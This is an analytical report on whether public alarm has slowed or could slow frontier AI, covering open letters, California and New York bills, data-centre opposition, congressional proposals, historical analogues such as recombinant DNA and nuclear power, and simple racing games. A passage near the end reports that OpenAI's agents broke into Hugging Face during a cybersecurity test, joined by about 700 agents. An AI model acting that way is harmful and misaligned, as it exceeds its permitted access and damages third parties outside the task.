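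Miller also thought that stigma makes laws work, because people who believe an activity is evil will report it themselves, so the state needs less surveillance. He argued that revulsion at poison gas in the First World War made a ban on chemical weapons fairly easy to agree, and that the same happened with human cloning in the 1990s. One reader objected that his reasoning about sex would have predicted bans on video games and the internet. The same reader thought cloning a poor comparison, because its benefits were uncertain and its materials specialised, whereas better AI brings immediate benefits and every part of the economy uses computers. Another reader expected a backlash but doubted that it would slow AI by much, since harms from the misuse of narrow systems would provoke it, and most of the danger lies elsewhere.

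So far the evidence favours the sceptics. Some of the hostility Miller predicted has appeared. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But this distrust hadn't put investors off in March 2025, almost two years after Miller's essay, when OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round at a valuation of $300 billion. Some researchers do avoid capabilities work because they think it could kill everyone, but their absence would delay a model only if the companies couldn't hire others who were nearly as good. Miller's forecast covers the two decades to 2043, so he could still be right, though by the forecasts described earlier, a delay that comes so late may not help.

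Another objection to relying on reputation is that a company under public pressure has a reason to do whatever looks safe, which may not be what makes its models safe. Good alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so a firm that needs to calm the public might move money from researchers to its compliance and press departments. Governments face the same temptation, and some people see examples in environmental policy, such as bans on plastic straws and hostility to nuclear power. In one hypothetical case, the public turns against a common method of training models from human feedback, legislators restrict it, and companies switch to a more dangerous method that the public has not heard of.

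*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that even insincere commitments constrain the people who make them. Most managers find it hard to keep saying one thing and doing another, and activists, investors and regulators can quote their statements back at them. BP began calling itself "Beyond Petroleum" around 2000, and ExxonMobil published reports on climate risk in 2018 after years of shareholder pressure. According to the essay, much of this was greenwashing, but the realistic alternative was no change at all.

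In February 2025, BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy and raised its spending on oil and gas after investors began to demand higher returns. This suggests that a company's promise lasts only about as long as somebody powerful wants it kept. Promises are more reliable where a law makes breaking them expensive, as California's now does to some extent. But neither side of this argument addresses delay, since a company can be sincere, publish everything, and still finish its next model on schedule.

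### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the following week, 58 to 61% of US adults told YouGov they would support a pause, depending on how the question described it. Another group repeated the poll and found 51% support.

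No major developer paused. In May, less than two months into the proposed six-month pause, Google said that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so OpenAI may have done much of what the letter asked. But he said this while criticising the letter for lacking technical detail, and there is no sign that OpenAI had changed its plans. The letter therefore either didn't delay frontier AI or delayed it too little for anyone outside the companies to see.

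Its supporters can point to indirect effects. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in September 2023 that the letter had had more impact than he expected, and mentioned US Senate hearings and the international AI safety summit that Britain was about to host. Governments did pay much more attention to extreme risks that year than before. In October President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. The order didn't require anyone to delay a run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news when the letter appeared, so some of this would surely have happened without the letter.

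On 22 October 2025 the institute published a more ambitious demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement gathered more than 100,000 signatures within weeks. Its main achievement was probably to attract a broader coalition than in 2023.

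Unlike the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement set no threshold, which weakened it as a way to cause delay. The letter specified a model and a number of months, so anyone could check whether a company had stopped. Under the statement, a developer could keep training larger models and deny that any of them was superintelligence. No company stopped because of it, and Anthropic's capability scores rose unusually fast only a few months later, in the jump described in the previous section. The statement may have made it easier for politicians to propose strong laws in 2026, but so much else happened that year that it is difficult to tell how much it contributed.

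### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California came closest to a binding restriction in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and pay for yearly audits from 2026. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Both chambers passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

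Because of the veto, SB 1047 delayed nothing. It might not have delayed much as law either. A company that thought its model was safe could have trained it without approval, and audits would have been annual. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The bill might therefore not have covered them, though it let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027. Liability could have mattered more, since a company that could be sued over a catastrophe might well spend a few extra weeks on testing, and those weeks could add up across several generations of models.

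Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious safety incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, as defenders of insincere commitments would hope. But the fine is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and the law doesn't require developers to stop while an official reads what they have published.

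In New York, as in California, the governor would not accept the part of the AI bill most likely to cause a delay. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this rule and brought the act close to California's law.

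Public concern may have done more to protect these laws than to strengthen them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. State attorneys general, children's advocates and many Republicans had opposed the ban. The vote kept stronger state laws possible, but it did not delay any dangerous capability in the meantime.

### Data centres

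Opposition to data centres has stopped more than all the letters and safety bills combined. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found in the spring of 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near them, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. TechRadar reports that in a poll for the research service Heatmap Pro that August, 75% of registered voters were opposed, and strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year. (The Annenberg figure of 61% is lower because respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed one.) Fourteen states were considering moratoriums on new projects, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*.

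On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on local measures to restrict data center construction. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are evidence that public concern can lead to binding decisions within months. But the measures restrict construction in different ways, and some may apply where no company had planned to build.

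Estimates of what opponents have blocked are rough. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local campaigns, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. But a project's price is a poor guide to its computing power, and "delayed" can mean anything from a postponed hearing to several years in court. Heatmap Pro's count for 2025 is more useful. It found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects after local opposition, and that these would have used about 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. By comparison, OpenAI alone said that September that it had nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity planned with its partners. The 2026 total is probably much higher, given the polls and the votes.

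Cancelling a data centre does not necessarily delay a model, since developers can build in the next county, rent other machines, or turn away customers to free up their own. Some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway for lack of power or money, and many data centres do little AI work. If opposition still left frontier developers with a tenth less computing power than they would otherwise have had, which seems a high estimate, the earlier formula implies that a dangerous capability a year away would arrive three to six weeks late.

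Large data centres usually take a year or more to build, so a project that a town rejected in November 2026 would mostly have supplied computing power in 2028 or later. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right to expect the first superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the current opposition comes too late to delay it much. The opposition could matter considerably more if progress is slower than they expect. A lasting belief that America is a hard place to build could also discourage investment in chips and power plants years ahead, making the effect larger than any list of cancelled projects suggests.

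Most of this opposition doesn't seem to be about dangerous research. Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll offered only those three reasons, so it could not have recorded objections to what the data centers were for. But other evidence also suggests that dangerous research isn't the main concern. Navigator Research found that energy use and higher utility bills were the greatest concern across both parties. A Quinnipiac analyst told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people were troubled by noise, water and taxes, and by not understanding exactly what the industry is. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% worried about electricity costs, while half feared that AI might put someone in their household out of work.

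Companies can satisfy such complaints without slowing down, by paying for their own power stations, recycling their cooling water, and building further from houses. Navigator also found that protecting people from the costs of data centres was more popular than slowing or stopping construction. If politicians follow that preference, they will secure cheaper electricity and quieter neighbourhoods, but companies will still build the data centres. Pennsylvania passed new rules for data centres in its 2026–27 budget, and Shapiro now says the state has the strictest guardrails in the country. Such rules may even speed up construction if they make local people more willing to accept it.

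Opposition to data centres can delay dangerous AI whatever its motive, since a computer that nobody builds can't train a dangerous model. But the delay lasts only as long as the opposition, and people who object because of their utility bills have no reason to continue once those bills fall. Their opposition is also hard to direct at particular projects, since it blocks a data centre for hospital records as readily as one for frontier research.

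### Bills in Congress

Federal legislation is where public concern could still cause the kind of delay the first premise requires. Some members of Congress now talk of delay. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, saying that "we need to pump the brakes" until there are rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing.

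By 4 December 2026 there were three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, pay for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ a good deal in how they might affect the pace of development:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so any delay would have to come from the regulator using its power to block a model.
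- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

How much requiring approval before release would slow AI development depends on what counts as release. If a company could use the model for its own research while it waited, customers would get it later, but the next model might still arrive on time. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth are the only measure in this record aimed directly at the pace of development. Most of the act's provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July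 2028, after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist.

Trump would have to sign any of these bills, or Congress would have to override his veto. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that he has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. The polls give legislators good reason to think voters would approve of a strong bill, but much less reason to think voters would punish anyone who blocked it. An amendment that brought forward the limits on capability growth could gain more time than everything campaigners have won since 2023, but it would also be the part the companies had most reason to fight.

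## Older technologies that public concern slowed

Campaigns against frontier AI are only a few years old, but public concern has delayed some other technologies for decades. Grace lists about ten valuable technologies that people slowed over safety or ethical concerns. Four of them are documented well enough to examine how long the work stopped, whether it moved elsewhere, what people did with the time, and how the reputations of those who gave the warning fared.

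### Gene splicing in the 1970s

Biologists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York about a planned experiment. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. During the controversy that followed, Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most such research in the United States.

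By 1973 splicing had become much easier, and Berg agreed to lead a small committee on its hazards. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

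The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and voted to replace it with safety rules, which the NIH turned into detailed guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments required weaker bacteria and more secure laboratories, with airlocks and showers at the top level. For some, researchers had to use a strain of which only one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, and little was left of them by 1982. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who sat on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the moratorium and guidelines set the research back by two or three years at most.

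That is longer than any delay campaigners can show for AI, and well over the year suggested earlier as a benchmark. But Walters was describing a whole field, and the delay to any particular achievement may have been much shorter. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes the race to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines were strict about natural animal DNA because it might carry unknown virus fragments. Genentech, founded in 1976, avoided these restrictions by hiring chemists to build the insulin gene from scratch. It succeeded in September 1978, before the NIH had relaxed the rules. Its rival Walter Gilbert, at Harvard, was using natural DNA. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls having to fly his team and their equipment to a secure laboratory at Porton Down in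 England.

Genentech avoided a restriction by switching to a method that happened to be safer. AI developers who switch methods to avoid a restriction might not end up with a safer method.

Compliance also got worse once there was money to be made. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the clones after discovering the breach and only later destroyed them. An observer in one laboratory there thought it was "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The moratorium also had no effect on people who didn't care what Berg's committee thought. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that went on to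 use genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics.

Scientists spent much of the time they gained on laboratory safety, developing the weakened bacteria and testing whether spliced viruses could infect animals. Fredrickson complained that the rules also restricted the experiments that would have shown how large the risks were. The organisers of Asilomar had ruled out discussion of military uses. The geneticist George Church, who worked under Gilbert, told The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* that the debate had ignored bioterrorism and was almost entirely about accidents.

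Berg and his colleagues kept their standing even though the dangers turned out to be small. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980, and Walters believes the episode made the public more confident that scientists would be honest about risks in future. It probably helped that the committee had said it did not know how large the danger was. Relations among scientists fared worse. By 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, was complaining that the rules were loosening too slowly. Within two years some of her fellow organisers wanted to abolish the advisory committee they had asked for.

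### The fight in Cambridge

The wider public got involved after the scientists had resumed work. In June 1976 a Boston weekly reported that Harvard planned to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings and campaigned for a ban. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. It covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of laboratory security, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a critical account written at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three or four months; articles in The Harvard Crimson give different figures.

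The council also asked a board of citizens to study the question. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council adopted almost everything the board proposed. Vellucci tried to add a complete ban, but his amendment failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Vellucci then voted for the ordinance.

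The moratorium covered one city for about seven months, and some researchers left. Tom Maniatis had just become an assistant professor at Harvard and never moved into his laboratory there. He went to Cold Spring Harbor, and then to the California Institute of Technology after reading that Cambridge had extended the moratorium. Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis* suggests that the move helped him, because he had no teaching or administration to do. At Cold Spring Harbor his group made the first full-length copy of a mammalian gene, so the moratorium quite possibly sped up his research.

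### Nuclear power in the United States and Germany

Nuclear power is the usual example of a valuable technology that public fear stopped. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. The article, written after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, reported that average construction time had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. Time blamed safety and environmental concerns for the increase, but thought slower growth in electricity demand had also hurt the industry.

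Other causes may well have mattered more than fear. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) shows that about 40% of the American reactors ever cancelled had been cancelled before 1979. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, then by around 3%. Utilities normally kept 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand required, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for anyone halfway through a ten-year construction project. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

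This is good evidence that the Three Mile Island accident was not solely to blame, but weaker evidence that campaigners made no difference, since the anti-nuclear movement was active for years before the accident. Comparing nuclear plants with coal plants is more informative, because interest rates and falling demand affected both. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that in American states with stronger environmental politics, nuclear plants cost more to build but coal plants did not. The study calls this suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs, which seems about right. It also notes that many leading environmentalists of the time preferred coal.

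After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the number of reactors in the world grew much more slowly, mainly because democracies built fewer. Public fear contributed to this, and so did industries that competed with nuclear power. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American congressional campaigns after Chernobyl, and that members of Congress who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against nuclear power much more often after the disaster. Campaigners against frontier AI have no ally that is as rich as the oil and coal industries and has as much to gain from the campaign's success.

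Because of opposition to nuclear power, utilities in democracies also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and these reactors had more accidents than newer ones. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, but they warn against taking the number literally. The estimate comes from a preliminary paper and does not subtract the years of life that would have been lost to accidents at the reactors nobody built.

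The cost in Germany is better measured. Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, and a government that included the Green Party passed a law in 2002 to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors in 2010 but changed its mind after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. It shut eight of the country's 17 reactors that year, and the last three closed in April 2023. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly records from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of €3 to 8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The paper concludes that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

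Germany built a lot of wind and solar power in these years, but it could have replaced more coal if it had kept its reactors running. Campaigners suffered little political harm as a result. The Greens returned to government in 2021, and a Green minister was responsible for energy when the last reactors closed. Everyone could see Fukushima on television, but deaths from air pollution are hard to connect to a decision about reactors.

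### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The EU allowed imports of genetically modified soybeans in 1996, just after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef. Europeans had little reason to trust officials who said a new food was safe. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the crops, supermarkets removed them from their own-brand products, and the EU approved no more after October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until there were laws on labelling and tracing the crops. The halt ended after five years and seven months, in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn.

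Farmers outside the EU kept planting genetically modified crops, and the worldwide area grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. European livestock ate much of the harvest, since the EU kept importing modified soybeans it had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals without justification. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

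If the same thing happened with AI, a long halt in Europe would hardly delay the first dangerous model. But countries that reject a technology can also slow it elsewhere, because its developers lose customers. In May 2004 Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat it had developed for North America, partly because buyers in Europe and Japan had said they would refuse it. A ban on using certain AI models could have a similar effect if it covered a large enough share of the market, though AI companies have other customers.

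The EU used the time to write the laws that the five governments had asked for, but this satisfied few of the opponents. A 2010 Eurobarometer survey found about three people against genetically modified food for every one in favour. A 2015 law let member states ban the crops on their own territory, and more than half did. If a pause is meant to end when certain conditions are met, some of its supporters will probably want it to continue anyway.

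Greenpeace kept the sympathy of the European public but became very unpopular with biologists. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter demanding that it end its campaign against genetically modified crops, especially a rice engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. The warnings of 1974 provoked no comparable protest from scientists.

### Harvard's balloon

SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was meant to study how particles behave about twenty kilometres up. Some scientists think that spraying large amounts of such particles could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The 2014 paper *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* proposed using less than a kilogram of sulphuric acid per flight, containing less sulphur than a passenger jet emits in a minute. It acknowledged the worry that such research can make a technology harder to stop later,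 but argued that the equipment would be far too expensive to use for cooling the planet.

ETC Group, a campaign organisation, opposed Harvard's solar geoengineering project, SCoPEx, from 2015. Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, according to Shaw and Stock in *An Update on SCoPEx*. The researchers planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021, only to test the balloon, without releasing any particles. The Harvard Crimson (2021) reported that the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight under pressure from the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people. The team told the committee in late 2023 that it meant to suspend the project, and Harvard announced its end on 18 March 2024. ETC Group's *Another defeat for solar geoengineering* (2024) called this a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples. The project never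 carried out a field test, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*.

Less careful people had gone ahead in the meantime. In April 2022 an American entrepreneur released two weather balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, with no instruments to show whether they had reached the stratosphere. He then started a company that sold "cooling credits" for further launches. Another start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles. Stopping SCoPEx, the most open and closely supervised project, didn't stop these others. But they might have gone ahead even if SCoPEx had flown, so we can't conclude that the campaign backfired.

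Members of the advisory committee argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) that common rules agreed in advance could reduce such conflicts. Harvard had formed the committee about five years after the proposal and four years after ETC Group began to object.

### Restraint by scientists and opposition from outside

Berg's committee could stop experiments within weeks because it was asking the scientists who did them, most of whom depended on the NIH for money. It could also limit the pause to two kinds of experiment, whereas the opponents of SCoPEx stopped a flight that would have released nothing. But scientists who pause their own research usually want to resume it. They took only seven months to agree on terms for resuming, and outsiders who worried about how companies or armies might use the technology had almost no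 say in those terms.

Opposition from outside took longer to have an effect and lasted much longer once it did. Nobody could call off the campaign against nuclear power when the evidence of coal's harms grew stronger. This persistence is an advantage for someone who thinks AI needs to be delayed for decades, but a serious risk for someone who wants two years to complete a safety programme.

Cambridge shows that opponents outside the field can change their minds. The citizens on the review board had no experiments to protect, and they reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. But the board had months to study one clearly defined question, far more than voters usually get.

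The scientists also couldn't control the alarm they had started. Fredrickson describes half a decade of hearings, lawsuits and recriminations after Asilomar, and thinks the scientists endangered their own freedom by voluntarily restricting themselves. In his memoir he estimates that the subject took up at least half his time from 1976 to 1978. Federal, state and local legislators proposed many legal controls in these years. The National Library of Medicine says none became law, though Cambridge did pass an ordinance.

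Some AI researchers have also called for restraint, but they are in a weaker position than Berg was. Competing companies do most of the frontier work, and no single agency pays for it. A better comparison may be biology after 1976, when Genentech and the university laboratories were racing to produce insulin and compliance had begun to slip.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

The four technologies differed from frontier AI in ways that should affect how easily anyone can slow it down.

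| Technology | Commercial value at the time | Number of builders | Military interest | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Mostly speculative | Many laboratories, one main funder | Little in the open, a secret Soviet programme | None |
| Nuclear power | High, but coal could replace it | A few manufacturers, dozens of utilities | High for weapons and submarines, low for power stations | Three well-known accidents |
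| Modified crops in the EU | High for seed companies, low for shoppers | A handful of companies | None | None from the crops, but mad cow disease had made people wary |
| SCoPEx | None | One team | Little | None |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very high | A handful of companies, with others close behind | High | Some incidents, no catastrophe |

Commercial value and military interest make AI harder to slow than the other four technologies. European shoppers gave up very little when supermarkets removed modified ingredients, while many people and businesses already rely on AI. A pause on building more capable models would reduce this difference, because companies could keep selling their existing models and customers would lose only the improvements. By contrast, Germany had to replace the electricity from a closed reactor the same day.

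Military interest may be the most serious obstacle, and scientists may not be able to stop a project that military officials want badly enough. The US Navy continued to build reactors for submarines while utilities were ordering none. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, an official committee chaired by Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to continue, and the United States tested its first such device in November 1952. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the bomb. This is the clearest case here of an expert losing access to government after recommending restraint. It wasn't a campaign to raise public alarm, however, because the committee gave its advice in secret.

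The small number of frontier developers is more encouraging. They need huge data centres, which are as hard to hide as nuclear power stations and need similar kinds of permission. The comparison holds only until a model is trained, because people can then copy it, which they can't do with a reactor.

Visible harm seems to matter less than one might expect. Chernobyl had an enormous effect, but biologists halted their experiments and Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops without either having hurt anyone. Both were easy to refuse, because the NIH could withhold a grant and a supermarket could change its supplier. Local officials can refuse permission for a data centre just as easily, which may be why opposition to AI has so far achieved most against data centres.

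### Campaigns that failed

These four cases are not a fair sample. People remember nuclear power and modified crops because the opposition succeeded, but few remember Vellucci's failed attempt to ban gene splicing. The activist Jeremy Rifkin also failed at the national level. Yi recounts that in March 1977 he and other protesters disrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences, chanting "we will not be cloned". Within two years the NIH was relaxing its rules.

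An attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, failed more completely. In March 2008 two men sued in a court in Hawaii because they feared the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists switched it on that September, and a judge dismissed the case later that month. Nine days after the start, a faulty electrical connection set the collider back 14 months, but the lawsuit caused no delay.

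By the standards of the table, the collider should have been easy to stop, because it had one builder, no commercial value and no military use. But the campaign lacked support from physicists, nearly all of whom thought the danger was zero. Campaigners against frontier AI have several of the field's most respected scientists on their side, as the biologists did in 1974, so the collider campaign's failure is less discouraging for them than it looks.

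Forgotten failures make public concern look more powerful than it is, but people can also underestimate it, because if scientists avoid a subject that would embarrass them, or investors refuse to fund it, there may never be a technology to remember. Grace suspects that this happens in fields that researchers find distasteful, though she admits that outsiders can't easily tell these from hopeless fields. Without a count of all campaigns, including obscure ones, no one can use history to estimate how likely the next one is to succeed. These cases do show that delays of more than a year are possible, though the longest were for technologies that people could replace or do without.

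## Whether the delay falls on the dangerous projects

Suppose a careful company is twelve months from building a dangerous AI and a careless rival is fifteen months away. A campaign to raise public alarm persuades the careful company to take six extra months and has no effect on the rival. The dangerous AI now arrives three months later, but the careless company builds it first. Whether the campaign helped depends on how much safer the careful company was and on what people can do with the extra three months.

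### Who slows down under pressure

Scott Alexander's main objection to slowing AI in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022) is that restraint in one place leaves the lead to others. He compared AI developers and AI safety people to oil companies and environmental activists who go to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". He suggested that the safety people might need to be more hostile, either by glaring a little at a friend who goes into capabilities research or by pushing for rules that would hamstring the industry. He gave the European ban on genetically modified crops as an example of regulation that worked, but it also illustrates his objection, since farmers elsewhere went on planting the crops.

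Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a more specific version of the objection in reply to Grace. If campaigners win public support, voters may call for limits on computing power at companies trying to build AGI. Those limits would bind the companies that have safety teams and talk openly about the risk. They might not cover a company that scoffs at the idea of AGI and insists it is only making powerful tools, even if its models are just as capable.

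The objection is plausible because criticism hurts some companies more than others. A company that hires people who worry about AI will lose more employees than other companies when critics call the work immoral, and those who leave are probably the ones who would have argued for caution. Critics can also hold a company to the safety promises it has published.

Regulation might slow safety research as well. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *We can prevent progress conceptual clarity and inspiration* was confident that the US government could slow AI developers with red tape, but had no confidence that it would spare their safety teams. The commenter thought slowing AI was worthwhile only if safety research did not slow at all. That condition is too strict, since a rule that halved capabilities research and cut safety research by a tenth would still help safety catch up. But much alignment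 research requires studying a frontier model, so it is hard to slow capabilities research without slowing safety research too.

The objection applies much more strongly to voluntary restraint than to laws. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 slowed only Anthropic, and Carl Shulman has argued that voluntary pauses in general shift influence to developers who continue. If a law required six weeks of security work from every developer, Anthropic's rivals would have to do work that Anthropic had already done.

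Companies with safety teams build many of the most capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test OpenAI was running. METR reported the next month that about 700 agents had joined the attack. If danger tends to appear first in the most capable models, slowing the leading companies is reasonable even when they are more careful than their competitors, provided that those competitors are well behind or slow down too.

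### Three games about racing

In each of Grace's three games, two players choose whether to build or pass, and a player who builds loses one unit. In the first, an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In the second, any building destroys everyone, so both players lose ten units and a builder loses one more. In the third, building by either player carries a 50% chance of that disaster, and if it doesn't happen, a lone builder takes the other's ten units.

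| Choices | Arms race | Any building destroys everyone | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds, one passes | builder 9, passer −10 | builder −11, passer −10 | builder −1, passer −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the other side does, so both build and each gets −1, when both could have had 0 by passing. When any building destroys everyone, passing is always better, even if the rival builds. With a 50% chance of disaster, each side does best by copying the other. If the rival passes, passing gives 0 and building gives −1. If the rival builds, building gives −6 and passing gives −10.

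The same calculation works for any probability of disaster p. A lone builder expects

−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p,

which is more than 0 when p is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, building gives −1 − 10p and passing gives −10, so building is better when p is below 90%. Each side should therefore always build below 45%, copy the other between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%.

An alarm campaign can change the game by convincing the players that p is higher than they thought. When p is below 45%, both players would benefit from an agreement to stop, but each would gain by cheating, so somebody has to enforce it. Between 45% and 90%, neither player wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping.

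Even then, each government has to believe that the other is keeping the agreement not to build. If the chance of disaster is 50%, a government that sees more than a 20% chance that its rival is secretly building does better to build too. That threshold rises to 50% when the chance of disaster is 60%, and to 80% when it is 75%. So two governments that would both prefer to stop could easily end up racing.

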